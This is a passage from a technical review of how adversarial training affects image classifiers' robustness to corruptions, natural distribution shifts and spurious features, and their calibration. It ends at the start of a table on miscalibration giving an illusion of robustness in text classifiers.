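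Even so, the network trained at 8/255 probably lost less accuracy to the corruptions than the ordinary network, which fell by 20.5 points from 95.1%. If the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 80% to 87%, as in the experiments by Tsipras and colleagues and by Raghunathan and colleagues, it lost only 6 to 14 points. In Taori and colleagues' terms, it probably had positive effective robustness but no relative robustness. A budget of 1/255 improves both kinds of robustness, because it lowers clean accuracy by less than 2 points.

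The table compares adversarial training, at the best perturbation budget found for each dataset, with two other ways of altering the training images. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with a tenth of its classes. AugMix mixes several altered versions of each image, and the variant shown also penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean / corrupted | ImageNet-100: clean / corrupted |
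|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% / 74.6% | 86.6% / 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% / 82.7% | 86.5% / 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% / 83.4% | 86.3% / 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% / 85.0% | 83.8% / 55.2% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 95.0% / 88.6% | 88.4% / 59.3% |

On ImageNet-100, adversarial training improved accuracy by less than a point, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. Training with Gaussian noise has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. AugMix doesn't have this advantage, and it beat adversarial training by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNet-100. Kireev and colleagues chose each method's settings using the test corruptions, though they report that choosing them on separate corruptions gave the same results.

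It is surprising that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images. The best ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, but the corruptions change an image by at least ten times as much, and robustness to attacks does not extend far beyond the training budget. Kireev and colleagues explain part of the effect by comparing adversarial training with training on noisy images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel value nearly always has an ℓ2 length close to 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8, on a CIFAR-10 image. A network trained only on images with this noise learns to handle disturbances of only that size. Its loss was lowest at almost exactly the training noise level, and higher on both cleaner and noisier images. Mixing in unaltered images mostly fixed this, and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%.

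Adversarial training avoids the problem because it minimises the worst loss anywhere within the perturbation budget, not the average loss at one distance. It is less clear why protection against such small perturbations should extend to large corruptions. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the explanation may involve a known link between errors under noise and distance to the decision boundary.

ℓ2 adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in each category of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital), but it lowered accuracy on fog and reduced contrast, as did every other method tested. The frequencies that fog and reduced contrast affect may explain these drops.

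Kireev and colleagues perturbed the network's internal activations as well as the pixels during training. Adding this method to AugMix without its consistency penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.3% to 54.8% on ImageNet-100. The network therefore seems to learn something from adversarial perturbations that it does not learn from varied training images.

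### Why ImageNet-C may no longer test a shift

A corruption is only a distribution shift if the network hasn't trained on similar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C's corruptions don't meet this condition for networks trained on huge web image collections such as LAION. The web is full of blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures, and the researchers easily found images in LAION that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions.

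The replacement for ImageNet-C uses six deliberately strange distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. These distortions appear to be less familiar than ImageNet-C's, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the features that a network extracts from two image collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had also levelled off among the better networks, while accuracy on the new benchmark still varied widely.

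Neither test is conclusive. FID depends on the network that supplies the features, and a test can be hard because the distortion destroys the object rather than because the distortion is unfamiliar. A further experiment mostly resolves the second problem. Training a network on the distortions raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the information was evidently still in the images.

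Exposure to corrupted web images doesn't fully explain why modern networks do well. In a laboratory experiment with 19 people, the best networks matched or beat the best person on most of the new distortions, which the networks had probably never seen.

The test corruptions were still mostly new to Kireev and colleagues' networks, which were trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100. But a web-trained network may score higher on ImageNet-C than an adversarially trained ImageNet network because its training data included similar images, so the difference is poor evidence about which training method makes a network more robust.

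### Photographs from new sources

Taori and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on natural shifts, because they compare each network with ordinary networks of the same clean accuracy. Of their 204 ImageNet networks, 86 used an intervention meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or image alterations. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, these interventions gave little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond that of the comparison networks.

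They also tested whether networks that resist attacks unusually well for their clean accuracy also do unusually well for it on ImageNetV2. Among the networks with interventions or extra data, the correlation was −0.05, compared with 0.24 for resistance to common corruptions. Both measures correct for clean accuracy, so it cannot have produced or hidden these results in the usual way. The comparison is therefore more informative about the effect of robustness than the RobustBench trend on CIFAR-10.1, which used raw accuracies.

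Adversarial training did affect results on the two video tests, where a network's score depends on its worst answer across all frames within ten of the original. These frames look nearly the same to a person, so the tests somewhat resemble an adversarial attack in which the perturbations come from natural movement.

| Video test | Average effective robustness of adversarially trained networks | Average relative robustness, ResNet-50s |
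|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |

The adversarially robust networks lost less accuracy between the original frame and the worst neighbouring frame than expected from their accuracy on the original frames. But their accuracy on the original frames was so much lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's that, on the first test, the ResNet-50 was still 8.5 points more accurate on the worst frames. An ordinary network is usually the better choice for video, unless consistency from frame to frame matters more than accuracy.

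ImageNet-R is a clearer success. It contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, which Taori and colleagues count as a natural shift because nobody edited the images for the test. One adversarially trained network that also filters noise from its internal features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. This is only one network, and the filtering may have contributed, but it shows that adversarial training can accompany better accuracy on at least one large shift. A painting often keeps an object's shape while changing its texture, so a preference for shape might be part of the reason.

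Larger training sets were the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but they didn't always help. One network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness on the dataset shifts, while another trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.2 points. The argument about web images also applies here, because a large collection may already include pictures like those in the test.

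### When the network can retrain on the new images

All the results so far come from networks tested on the new images without further training. Transfer learning takes a network trained on ImageNet and trains it again on a new task, reusing the features it has already learned. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and ordinary networks as starting points for 12 classification tasks, object detection and instance segmentation (outlining each object in a picture).

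The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy is therefore an incomplete measure of how useful a network's features are, and adversarial training seems to improve features in some way that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reflect.

This doesn't contradict the results on ImageNetV2, because in transfer learning the network gets labelled examples of the new images and can adjust its decisions to fit them. A robust network's features may be a good basis for learning to recognise types of aircraft, for example, even if its original classifier is no better on unfamiliar photographs. Researchers have since used about 31,000 networks to test how well such a network performs when the images for its new task also shift.

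### Does robustness itself survive a shift?

A network may stay resistant to attacks on shifted images even if its ordinary accuracy on them is unremarkable. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this resistance in 706 adversarially robust networks, attacking each on shifted images with the kind of attack it had been trained against. Their 23 shifted datasets covered the 15 common corruptions and eight natural shifts, four for CIFAR-10 networks and four for ImageNet networks.

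Li and colleagues separately tested the networks on the original images, using six kinds of attack that the networks had not been trained against. Two were norm-bounded attacks, one with a larger budget and one with a different norm. The other four changed the colours, bent the image slightly or limited the change by a measure of how different two images look. Because the full benchmark needs so many attacks, they replaced AutoAttack with an attack that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

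For networks trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on the shifted datasets and, in separate tests, by an average of 18 points under the unseen attacks. The corresponding drops were 27 and 22 points for ImageNet ℓ∞ networks, and 20 and 42 points for CIFAR-10 ℓ2 networks.

Robust accuracy on the original test images predicted robust accuracy on many of the shifts, in a strong linear relation. Li and colleagues also report that more robust networks lose more points, and conclude that improvements on the standard test bring diminishing returns elsewhere. Averaged over the shifted datasets and unseen attacks, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in their main table fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, a loss of 31 points, and the least robust fell from 43.3% to 25.0%, a loss of 18. Both kept about 57% of their original robust accuracy, so the larger loss in points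 may sound worse than it is.

These results are about accuracy under attack, so they don't imply that more robust networks are better at classifying unattacked shifted images. The 20 networks in the same table all lose between 16 and 19 points of ordinary accuracy on the shifted datasets, although their robust accuracies range from 43% to 71%. For example, a network with 66.2% robust and 88.7% clean accuracy gets 70.6% on shifted images, while one with lower robust accuracy (59.8%) but higher clean accuracy (89.6%) gets 71.5%. Among these networks, clean accuracy predicts ordinary accuracy under shift better than robust accuracy does. Clean accuracy probably also accounts for much of the RobustBench trend.

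Some networks also differ greatly from their predicted robust accuracy. One training method, HAT, ranked 22nd on the original images and 57th after the shifts. Its robust accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with 9 for the average network. Another network rose from 70th to 3rd because it was unusually good at resisting unseen attacks. More generally, robustness to norm-bounded attacks was a poor predictor of robustness to other kinds of attack. Li, Wang and colleagues extrapolate their fitted lines to estimate that current methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy on the shifted ImageNet datasets.

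### When a misleading cue stops working

A *spurious feature* predicts the class in the training images but isn't part of what defines that class. If most photographs of ducks show water, a network can score well by detecting water, and then fail on a duck standing in a field. *Core features*, such as the bill and body shape, belong to the duck itself.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on spurious features. Several earlier papers had traced adversarial vulnerability to these features, which would suggest that adversarial training reduces reliance on them.

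Their theory uses a linear model that predicts a number Y from a list of features X. The true value is ⟨X, θ^opt⟩ plus random noise, where ⟨X, θ⟩ means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The true weights θ^opt are zero on all spurious features, but these features are correlated with the core ones. An attacker may change X by any δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε. The best attack pushes the prediction in whichever direction makes the error larger:

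$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The attacker's power depends on the size of the weights, measured with a matching norm q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Against an ℓ2 attack, this is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. Against an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of their absolute values, and against an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total change over all features, it is the largest single weight. If the features and noise are Gaussian, averaging over the data gives the loss that adversarial training tries to minimise:

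$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here σ_θ² is the model's ordinary mean squared error, c₁ is √(2/π), about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁². When ε = 0, the loss is the ordinary error. When ε is larger, smaller weights can lower the loss even if they add some error, and relying partly on spurious features is one way to make the weights smaller.

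Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on shifted data, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the data has one core feature and one spurious feature, which are always equal in training, and Y equals the core feature. A linear model with weights (1, 0) uses only the core feature, and one with weights (½, ½) uses both. Neither makes any errors on clean training data. An ℓ2 attacker can move the first model's prediction by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attack budget is split across two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model. If the features later become independent, the first model still makes no errors, but the second has a mean squared error of half the variance of Y.

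This advantage disappears with ℓ∞ attacks, because the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, which moves the prediction by up to ε in either model. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a model can use the spurious feature alone with a weight of ⅓, and the attacker can move its prediction by only ε/3. A feature that varies over a large range is harder to disrupt, even if it is unrelated to the object.

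Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in numerical experiments with two core and three spurious features. Reliance on the spurious features grew with the budget for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but for ℓ∞ attacks it grew only when the spurious features were on a larger scale. When they disturbed the correlations, performance dropped more for models that used all the features than for models limited to core features. The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for a bird and its background but less so for a misleading colour on the bird itself.

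### Do real networks rely more on backgrounds?

Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on photographs with 20 of the adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues published. The networks are ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, each trained with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks at one of five budgets. Their clean accuracy varies a lot. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 75.8%, while the ones trained with the largest budgets had 56.1% (ℓ2) and 54.5% (ℓ∞).

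To account for differences in clean accuracy, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on clean ones, and compared two shifts. ImageNet-C degrades the object and background together, so a background that suggested the right class still does. ObjectNet shows household objects in people's homes, often from unusual angles, so familiar backgrounds no longer help. All the networks had roughly the same ratio on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained ones had a lower ratio on ObjectNet. They concluded that adversarial training hurts accuracy under shift specifically when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

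The contrast is suggestive, but ordinary networks with unequal clean accuracy can also differ in this ratio, so Taori and colleagues' line would be a better control. On ObjectNet, some networks trained on more data departed notably from that line, but the adversarially trained ones did not, so any extra loss from adversarial training was probably modest. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, which could matter more than the background.

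Tests that change only the background avoid much of this difficulty. ImageNet-9 cuts out objects from nine broad classes and pastes them onto backgrounds taken from either another image of the same class or an image of a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random-class backgrounds measures how much a network depends on the background. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the one trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9%.

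Waterbirds is a dataset of images of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's learned features fixed and trained only a new final layer to tell the two kinds of bird apart.

| Test | ℓ2 networks with a larger gap than the ordinary network | ℓ∞ networks with a larger gap |
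|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The result is convincing for ℓ2 training, especially because the gaps mostly grew with the budget. For ℓ∞ training, 5 or 6 out of 10 is about what chance would give. Raw gaps may understate the effect, however, because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. Moayeri and colleagues obtained similar results with a wider ResNet and, for ℓ2 training, with five other architectures. But some of the wider ℓ∞ networks had a smaller gap than the ordinary one, and Moayeri and colleagues' theory doesn't explain why adversarial training would ever reduce reliance on the background.

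Moayeri and colleagues also compared the effects of adding noise to the object and to the rest of the image. As the ℓ2 budget grew, networks became relatively less sensitive to noise on the object. With ℓ∞ training, this happened on RIVAL10, which has ten quite distinct classes, but not on a version of the full ImageNet task. They suspect that backgrounds are weaker cues when there are 1,000 classes, since many classes share similar scenes. In their theory, the spurious features would then be smaller in scale and easier for an attacker to disrupt.

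A last experiment added a new spurious cue to ordinary CIFAR-10 training by making most images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener. When the test images were also tinted, networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, and this gain was up to four times the gain in clean accuracy. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker limited to that budget could not remove it. A spurious feature can therefore be robust to adversarial attack.

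### When adversarial training might reduce reliance on the cue

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed ℓ∞ results. It uses artificial data with two classes and two features. The core feature always matches the class, while the spurious feature matches it with probability ζ. Each feature has a *separability*, which is the distance between its two clusters of values relative to the spread within each cluster. A feature with high separability is easy to learn.

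Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change whenever the network does. Wang and colleagues study a simpler, two-stage version. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, use it to perturb the training examples, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed examples. They test both classifiers on clean data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time. If the second is more accurate, the perturbations have reduced reliance on the spurious feature.

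When the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature and strongly correlated with the class, adversarial training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations lowers accuracy on the balanced data, in line with Moayeri and colleagues. But training with ℓ∞ perturbations can raise accuracy when the spurious correlation is only moderate, or when the core feature is easier to learn. In the latter case, the benefit remains even if the spurious correlation is very strong.

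The second situation makes intuitive sense because an ℓ∞ attack moves both features by the same amount. Suppose the two classes are centred at +2 and −2 on the core feature and, in most examples, at +1 and −1 on the spurious one. Moving each feature by 0.1 towards the wrong class removes 5% of the core signal and 10% of the spurious signal, so relying more on the core feature should help the second classifier. An ℓ2 attack changes each feature in proportion to the weight the first classifier gave it, so it does the most damage to the feature with the larger weight.

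This fits the finding that ℓ2 training nearly always increased reliance on backgrounds while ℓ∞ training did so only about half the time, but it has not been checked on photographs. Wang and colleagues used linear classifiers and two-dimensional synthetic data, on which ordinary adversarial training behaved much like their two-stage version. They point out that separability is hard to measure in real images, so there is no easy way to tell beforehand whether adversarial training would make a particular network rely more or less on the background.

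## Are adversarially robust networks better calibrated?

Adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones, especially when they are wrong, but this doesn't usually make them better calibrated. On clean CIFAR-10 images, most robust networks have confidence well below their accuracy and a larger calibration error than an ordinary network.

### Lower confidence in right and wrong answers

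Grabinski and colleagues paired each of 71 robust networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboards (49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet) with a standard-trained network of the same architecture. They recorded each network's mean confidence on correct predictions and on incorrect ones, using clean images and images perturbed by PGD and Square Attack.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The robust networks were less confident in both cases. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were even more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. This is expected because PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, and the loss rises with the network's confidence in the wrong class. Square Attack hardly changed the robust networks' mean confidence, but it made the ordinary networks' confidence vary widely.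 The results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

The pairs are not closely matched. Some of the robust networks, but none of the ordinary ones, had extra training data. In 10 of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs, the robust network is the more accurate one on clean images. With standard training, WideResNet-28-10 reaches about 95% accuracy in some pairs and only 88% in others. Still, the robust networks were less confident in their errors so consistently that uneven training probably doesn't explain the difference.

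### An ECE that is too high

For clean CIFAR-10 images, Grabinski and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The second figure cannot be an ordinary ECE. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most the sum of their distances from 1. Averaging over the bins gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le (1 - \mathrm{acc}) + (1 - \mathrm{conf})$$

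where acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence over all predictions. The ordinary networks in the CIFAR-10 pairs have an average clean accuracy of about 92%, so a mean ECE of 0.67 would require an average confidence of about 0.4 or less. Yet the same paper describes these networks as highly confident in all their predictions. The figure also barely moves under PGD, where it is 0.68, even though the attack makes most of the answers wrong.

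The definition of ECE in the paper may explain the discrepancy. It has an extra parameter, p, and in terms of bins it amounts to

$$\mathrm{ECE}_p = \left(\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ECE. A larger p gives more weight to wide gaps, and as p grows the result approaches the widest gap in any bin. Grabinski and colleagues don't report p or their bins. For a network with 95% accuracy and 97% mean confidence, p would have to be above 6 to give 0.67. The widest gap could easily be that large, because a bin may contain only a few unusual predictions, but we could infer little from it about the typical prediction.

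Croce and colleagues also measured calibration on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks, using the ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins. Their standard network had an ECE of 0.04. The ℓ∞ robust networks averaged 0.21, and the worst reached 0.70. The two analyses give similar figures for robust networks (0.19 and 0.21), though this may be a coincidence if the measures differ. Their figures for standard networks are very different (0.67 and 0.04).

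The lower figure is much more believable. Croce and colleagues tested only one standard network in this comparison, but *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports an ECE of 0.025 for an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.061 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training therefore seems to make calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images several times worse.

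Results on other datasets give little support to the view that robust networks are better calibrated. On CIFAR-100, Grabinski and colleagues report almost equal mean clean ECEs, 0.30 for robust networks and 0.31 for ordinary ones. On ImageNet, they found a lower ECE for robust networks, but they tested only five, and the doubt about their measure applies here too. A later comparison of 326 ImageNet networks did not find that robustness goes with better calibration. Grabinski and colleagues say that robust networks are not always better calibrated on clean images, even though their confidence on errors is consistently lower.

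### How less overconfidence can mean worse calibration

Grabinski and colleagues pair confidence on errors, o, with "under-confidence", u, which is one minus the mean confidence on right answers. Weighting each by how often it applies gives the difference between mean confidence and accuracy:

$$(1-\mathrm{acc})\,o - \mathrm{acc}\,u = \mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc}$$

Good overall calibration needs the two terms on the left to balance. Lowering o shrinks the first term, but for an accurate network this term is already small because the network makes few errors. If confidence on right answers also falls, the second term grows much faster than the first shrinks.

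Suppose an ordinary network is right on 95% of images, with a mean confidence of 0.98 when right and 0.80 when wrong. Its overall mean confidence is 0.97, which is 0.02 above its accuracy, and by the bound above its ECE is at most 0.08. Now suppose a robust network is right on 85% of images, with a mean confidence of 0.65 when right and 0.40 when wrong. Its mean confidence on errors is half the ordinary network's, but its overall mean confidence is 0.61, which is 0.24 below its accuracy, so its ECE is at least 0.24.

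Most of the robust networks that Croce and colleagues studied are like the second network. They searched a very wide range of temperatures for the one that minimised each network's ECE, and for most ℓ∞ networks it was below 1, a sign of underconfidence. Rescaling with this temperature greatly reduced the difference in ECE between robust and ordinary networks but did not remove it. Because the search minimised ECE directly, the remaining difference did not come from a badly chosen temperature. A single temperature can raise or lower confidence overall, but it can't fully correct a network that is overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others.

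Adversarial training probably causes this underconfidence because the network learns its probabilities from attacked images. A robust CIFAR-10 network might classify 85% of clean test images correctly but only 55% of attacked ones, so confidence that matches its accuracy on attacked images is too low for clean ones. TRADES would have a similar effect because it penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image.

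If this explanation is right, networks trained with weaker attacks should be less underconfident. The ℓ2 results of Croce and colleagues weakly support this prediction. Most ℓ2 networks were also underconfident and worse calibrated than the standard one, but one had an ECE of 0.014, against 0.037 for the standard network. After temperature scaling, a different ℓ2 network was best, at 0.010 against 0.011, a negligible difference.

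Not all robust networks are underconfident. Croce and colleagues found that the overconfident ones came from methods that push the decision boundary away from the training images, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses a fixed perturbation budget. One of these networks, from Ding and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of about 41% on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, which is low for the leaderboard but far above the 0% of normally trained networks.

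Architecture can also lower confidence without any adversarial training. The network with an ECE of 0.70 uses hypersphere embedding, which rescales its final features and weights to length one. Each class score is then between −1 and 1, and with ten classes no probability can exceed about 0.45 unless the network multiplies the scores by a constant. The network's clean accuracy is about 85%, so if it is underconfident throughout, its mean confidence must be about 0.15, barely above the 0.10 of a uniform guess. Grabinski and colleagues found unusually low confidence in both the adversarially trained and the standard-trained versions of this architecture. The network's calibration error therefore has little to do with robustness, but it raises the group's average.

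### Can confidence reveal a mistake?

For some uses, calibration matters less than whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. For example, a hospital could send the least confident predictions to a doctor even if predictions made with 60% confidence were right 85% of the time. The usual measure of this ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

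Grabinski and colleagues report these values for two architectures on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

For both architectures, the ordinary network's confidence on clean images is a better guide than the robust network's to whether an answer is right. But averaged over all the CIFAR-10 networks, robust and ordinary networks do about equally well on clean images, and on ImageNet the ordinary network does best. Robust networks are less confident in their errors, but this doesn't help much in spotting mistakes on clean images because they are also less confident in their right answers.

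The advantage of robust networks shows up when inputs are attacked. The ordinary ResNet-18's AUC of 0.09 means that its wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than its right ones, so checking its least confident predictions would find fewer errors than checking at random. Among robust networks, those with anti-aliased downsampling or learned activation functions had slightly higher AUCs, but the comparison included only one of each.

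Results on common corruptions were mixed. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks were much less confident in their errors than the ordinary ones, and on average their confidence distinguished correct from incorrect predictions somewhat better. They did worse on fog, brightness, contrast and saturation. Fog and reduced contrast are also the corruptions on which ℓ2 adversarial training lowered accuracy in Kireev and colleagues' experiments.

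Confidence can also help to detect images that belong to none of the network's classes. Ideally, a CIFAR-10 network would give low confidence to a photograph of a house number or a patch of fabric. Croce and colleagues tested this with images from CIFAR-100, SVHN and a collection of textures. ℓ∞ robust networks were generally worse than an ordinary network at distinguishing these images from CIFAR-10 images. Extra training data helped the ordinary network but not the robust ones. The ℓ2 networks were about as good as the ordinary one, and one ℓ2 network trained specifically for this task was better.

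In selective classification, a network declines to answer when its confidence is low. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* reports that few researchers have studied this together with adversarial robustness, and introduces a benchmark covering clean, attacked and corrupted images.

### Which images have unreliable confidence

Qin and colleagues compared images within a single ordinary network, whereas the comparisons so far are between networks. For each test image, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the network's answer and used its length as a measure of how robust the network is on that image. They sorted the images by this length into ten equal groups and measured accuracy, confidence and ECE in each. They did this with a ResNet-29 for CIFAR-10, a WideResNet for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-101 for ImageNet.

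Accuracy and confidence rose from the most easily attacked group of images to the most robust one, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. On the two CIFAR datasets, the gap between confidence and accuracy was widest for the easily attacked images and close to zero for the most robust ones. The same trend appeared on ImageNet, except that the network was relatively well calibrated on the most easily attacked images. Qin and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted less because ImageNet has more training data, but they did not test this.

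They also trained each network five times from different random starting points. The predicted probabilities varied much more between runs for easily attacked images than for robust ones. An easily attacked image lies close to the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary from one run to the next can change the prediction.

The most robust group could not have been very overconfident, because its accuracy is close to 100% and confidence cannot exceed 100%. The groups in which the network makes many errors are more informative. Low confidence kept the ECE small for the most easily attacked ImageNet images, but confidence stayed too high in the error-prone groups on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

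An ordinary network's confidence is least reliable on the images where the network is least robust, but this pattern doesn't predict how adversarial training affects calibration. Adversarial training might make the network more robust on all of these images and still lower its confidence too far, which seems to happen on CIFAR-10.

### Softer labels for easily attacked images

Qin and colleagues used the pattern to improve calibration. Ordinary training tells the network that the correct class has a probability of 1 and every other class 0, which encourages extreme confidence. *Label smoothing* makes this target less extreme. With Z classes and a smoothing strength s, the target for the correct class is

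$$t = 1 - s + \frac{s}{Z}$$

and each of the other classes gets s/Z. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. The same s normally applies to every image.

Their method, Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing (AR-AdaLS), divides the training images into ten groups by robustness and gives each group its own target. It also divides a separate validation set in the same way. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy in each validation group r and adjusts the target for the matching training group:

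$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\left(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r\right)$$

If a group has confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80, a step size α of 0.1 lowers its target by 0.01. This should reduce confidence, and the adjustment stops when confidence matches accuracy. The groups that are easiest to attack end up with the softest labels. Qin and colleagues say that sorting the training images by confidence would not work, because a network soon reaches almost 100% confidence on nearly all of them.

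The table shows ECE multiplied by 100. "One group" means the method adjusts a single target for all images, so comparing that row with the one below it isolates the effect of the robustness information. The clean results are for a WideResNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
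| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Several standard networks, averaged | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Using ten robustness groups lowered ECE in all four tests, most of all on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and hardly changed accuracy. Averaging the predictions of several standard networks lowered ECE more on corrupted ImageNet images, but it multiplies the computation needed. Combining the two methods, with targets based on the averaged predictions, gave the lowest ECE on corrupted images, at 4.4 on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on ImageNet.

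Temperature scaling is a strong alternative to AR-AdaLS because it needs no retraining. On clean images, it scored 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 4.26 on CIFAR-100 (lower is better), and AR-AdaLS did better on both. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling scored 14.0, slightly better than the 14.2 of a version of AR-AdaLS that needs less compute. That version measures each image's robustness only once, on an ordinary network. The full version, which keeps attacking the images during training, scored 13.2.

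The gains show that robustness is a useful way to sort images for this purpose. But another measure of difficulty, such as how often several networks classify an image differently, might have worked as well, because networks also tend to misclassify easily attacked images.

AR-AdaLS improved calibration by using attacks to sort the images by robustness, but it trained the network on clean images. The comparison also included confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains on attacked images and teaches the network to be less confident on them. This method did not improve calibration on clean images. Its ECE was about the same as that of standard training on CIFAR-10 (2.37) and worse on CIFAR-100 (7.95).

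### Does better calibration make a network robust?

Temperature scaling changes a network's confidence but not its answer to any image, perturbed or not. It can therefore change calibration without changing true robust accuracy. A training method that improves calibration might also improve robustness, but only by changing the network's answers.

*Measured* robustness can change, however, because attacks use the model's scores to search for inputs that fool it. Croce and Hein had shown this for image classifiers whose gradients vanish when confidence is extreme. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, studied the same problem in text classifiers, where an attacker replaces words or alters characters.

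Such an attack typically tries different changes, measures the network's confidence in its answer after each, and keeps those that lower it most. If confidence is stuck near 100% or near its lowest possible value, which is 50% with two classes, every change appears to do nothing. When Raina and colleagues varied the temperature of a single classifier, its accuracy under attack was lowest at moderate confidence and higher at both extremes.

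The table gives results for DeBERTa, a language model adapted to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The TextFooler and PWWS attacks replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. "Recalibrated" means the attacker first corrected the temperature on a private copy of the classifier, used that copy to find adversarial reviews, and then tried them on the unmodified classifier.

| Classifier | Unattacked | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
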